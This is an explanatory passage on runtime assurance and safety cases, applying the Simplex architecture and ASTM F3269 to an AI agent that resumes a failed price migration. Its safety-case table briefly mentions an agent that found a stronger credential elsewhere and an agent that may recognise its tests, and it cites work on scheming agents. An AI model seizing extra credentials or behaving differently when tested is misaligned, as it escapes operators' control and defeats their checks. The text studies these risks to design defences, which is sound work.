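*Runtime assurance* protects a system while it is running, rather than testing it before use. One version is the *Simplex architecture*, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. A complex controller normally runs the system because it performs better, while a simpler, verified controller stands by. A monitor switches to the simpler controller before the system can reach a state from which that controller could not recover it.

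ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269, 2021) applies the same idea to unmanned aircraft. Its main example is a system on US Air Force F-16 fighter jets, in which a monitor lets the pilot fly until the aircraft is about to hit the ground. An autopilot then pulls the aircraft away and gives control back to the pilot. The pilot, who may be disoriented or unconscious, is the "complex" controller in this case.

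For the migration, the simpler controller could be a short script that does the following:

1. It withdraws the agent's credential.
2. It waits until the database has finished or cancelled any unfinished batch.
3. It restores the price table from a copy made just before the migration.
4. It reopens the shop with the old software, which reads dollars.

ASTM distinguishes between the limit that the system must never cross and an earlier threshold at which the monitor takes over. The whole recovery has to fit between them. If the shop may stay closed for 30 minutes and the script needs 12, the monitor must take over within 18 minutes. Setting the threshold at 15 minutes leaves a three-minute margin.

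The standard also counts a situation as covered only if the monitor can detect the problem and the recovery function can deal with it. The script can correct wrong prices, but it won't help if the monitor checks only whether the shop is open. Collins Aerospace's slides *Run Time Assurance Architecture for Learning Enabled Systems* (2020) express the hope that any surprises left in a learned component will not affect safety. That can be true only in situations that both the monitor and the recovery function cover.

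### Why the fallback needs its own analysis

The simpler controller is a recovery action too, and simplicity does not make it harmless. ATR was a simple controller that pushed two throttles forward. ASTM lists a scenario in which the recovery function fails to keep the system within its limits, and it asks designers to control false activations and rapid switching back and forth. The four kinds of unsafe control action find specific problems in the restoring script:

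- Not given: the copy of the price table is missing or damaged.
- Given when harmful: the monitor mistakes a slow migration for a failed one and restores the prices just after the shop has reopened with the new software, which reads the restored dollars as cents.
- Wrong time or order: the script restores the table while the agent's last batch is still running, and the batch then multiplies 1,000 of the restored prices.
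- Wrong duration: the connection drops again when the script has restored half the table.

A fallback that uses the same network as the migration can fail for the same reason that started the incident, so the script should run on the database server itself. It should restore the whole table in a single transaction, so that an interruption leaves the table unchanged. If a supplier changes a price while the shop is closed, the restored copy will not include the change. The company can hold such updates until the migration is over, or accept losing them and list the affected products.

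In practice, this analysis can stop at a state that lasts without further action. Otherwise it could go on forever, since every fallback might need another. If the script fails, the shop stays closed until an engineer arrives. It loses sales, but the damage grows slowly and nobody pays a wrong price. An aircraft near the ground has no such state, which is one reason why the last fallback in aviation needs so much more evidence.

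### A short safety case for the repair

The company can now connect its evidence to a conclusion. The main claim is that the agent may resume a failed price migration without asking, because it will add acceptably little harm compared with leaving the shop closed until an engineer takes over. Five smaller claims support it:

| Claim | Evidence | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|
| The engineers know how resuming can do harm. | The STPA rows, past incidents and a review by someone who did not write the migration | Nobody can show that the list is complete. |
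| The agent cannot take any other recovery action on the live data. | The credential's permissions, and tests in which the database refused forbidden commands | The agent may find a stronger credential elsewhere, as the PocketOS agent did. |
| The migration converts each price exactly once. | The database's precondition, and faults injected before and after every batch | Another program may change prices or the progress record. |
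| The agent rarely does harm when it resumes. | No harm in 300 varied fault-injection runs, for a bound of 1% | Real faults may differ, and the agent may have recognised the tests. |
| If the repair fails, an engineer finds out in time. | Unannounced drills, including some at night | The fault that stops the migration may also block the alert. |

Safety engineers call such objections *defeaters*, and the company has to answer each one or openly accept the remaining doubt. It can answer the credential objection by running the agent on a machine that holds no other credentials and can reach only the migration tool, and the objection about other programs by locking the price table. The doubts about completeness and the tests will remain, so the argument should not depend on the agent behaving well. If the agent chooses badly, the precondition, the narrow credential and the final count should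 ensure that most of its mistakes only prolong the closure.

The company also has to decide how much harm is acceptable. With 20 recoveries a year, a bound of 1% allows up to one harmful recovery every five years. If the company will accept only one in ten years, it needs a bound of 0.5%, or 600 clean runs. It might also compare the agent with engineers who repair migrations by hand. If they make a harmful mistake one time in 50, a bound of 1% would favour the agent, provided its tests reflect real failures.

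In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) warn that AI-generated documents can look coherent even if nobody involved understands the system. They propose that the person who approves a system should be able to explain, predict and challenge its safety argument. For example, before approving the migration agent, a manager could predict what will happen if the connection drops after the database has saved batch 41, then check the prediction by watching the test.

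Barrett and colleagues applied their method to a fictional robotics company that wants to use a coding agent. They considered the risk of *scheming*, in which an agent secretly pursues its own goals, so few of their conclusions apply to honest mistakes during recovery. One that does is that customers would benefit from a safety case for the underlying model that they could build into their own, but AI developers do not currently provide one. The hosting company therefore has to treat the model as a part of unknown reliability.

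### What can be assured for scripts and for agents

The difference between scripted and improvised recovery affects every part of this argument:

| | Scripted recovery | Improvised recovery |
|---|---|---|
| Possible actions | Engineers can read them in the code. | They include anything that the agent's tools and permissions allow. |
| Response to the same fault | Usually the same each time | May differ, so tests need many repetitions |
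| What engineers can verify | The choice of action and its limits | Mainly the limits |
| After an update | Engineers can retest what changed and whatever depends on it. | A new model calls for the whole set of tests again. |
| A fault that nobody foresaw | The script may do nothing or the wrong thing. | The agent may find a solution or cause new harm. |

Verified limits can be strong evidence even for an agent. Doshi and colleagues modelled their calendar agent mathematically and used software to search every sequence of steps up to a certain length. Without rules, the search quickly found ways for private information to reach an outsider. With the rules in force, it found none, and the agent could still reschedule meetings. The result applies to a model of an agent with only three tools, not a working product, and it depends on private data being labelled correctly. Doshi and colleagues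 argue that general-purpose agents are difficult to secure because nobody can state precise safety requirements for such a wide range of work.

The same problem affects safety cases for whole AI models. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that the unexpected complexity of new capabilities makes it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power. By November, the company said it had introduced safety cases, along with a safety review before each new stage from research to release. A case for training or releasing a general-purpose model has to cover far more situations than a case for resuming one kind of migration, so it is more realistic to ask for rigour now in the narrower case.

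A company can also combine the two kinds of recovery. The agent reads the error, works out what went wrong and chooses whether to resume, restore the old prices or call an engineer. Scripts then carry out the choice. The engineers can analyse all three actions in advance, and the tests only have to measure how often the agent picks the wrong one and what happens when it does. However, limiting the agent to these actions makes it less able to solve unexpected problems. If the migration stopped because one product's price was the word "free", resuming would fail again and restoring would only postpone the problem. The agent could still suggest a correction, but an engineer would have to approve it.
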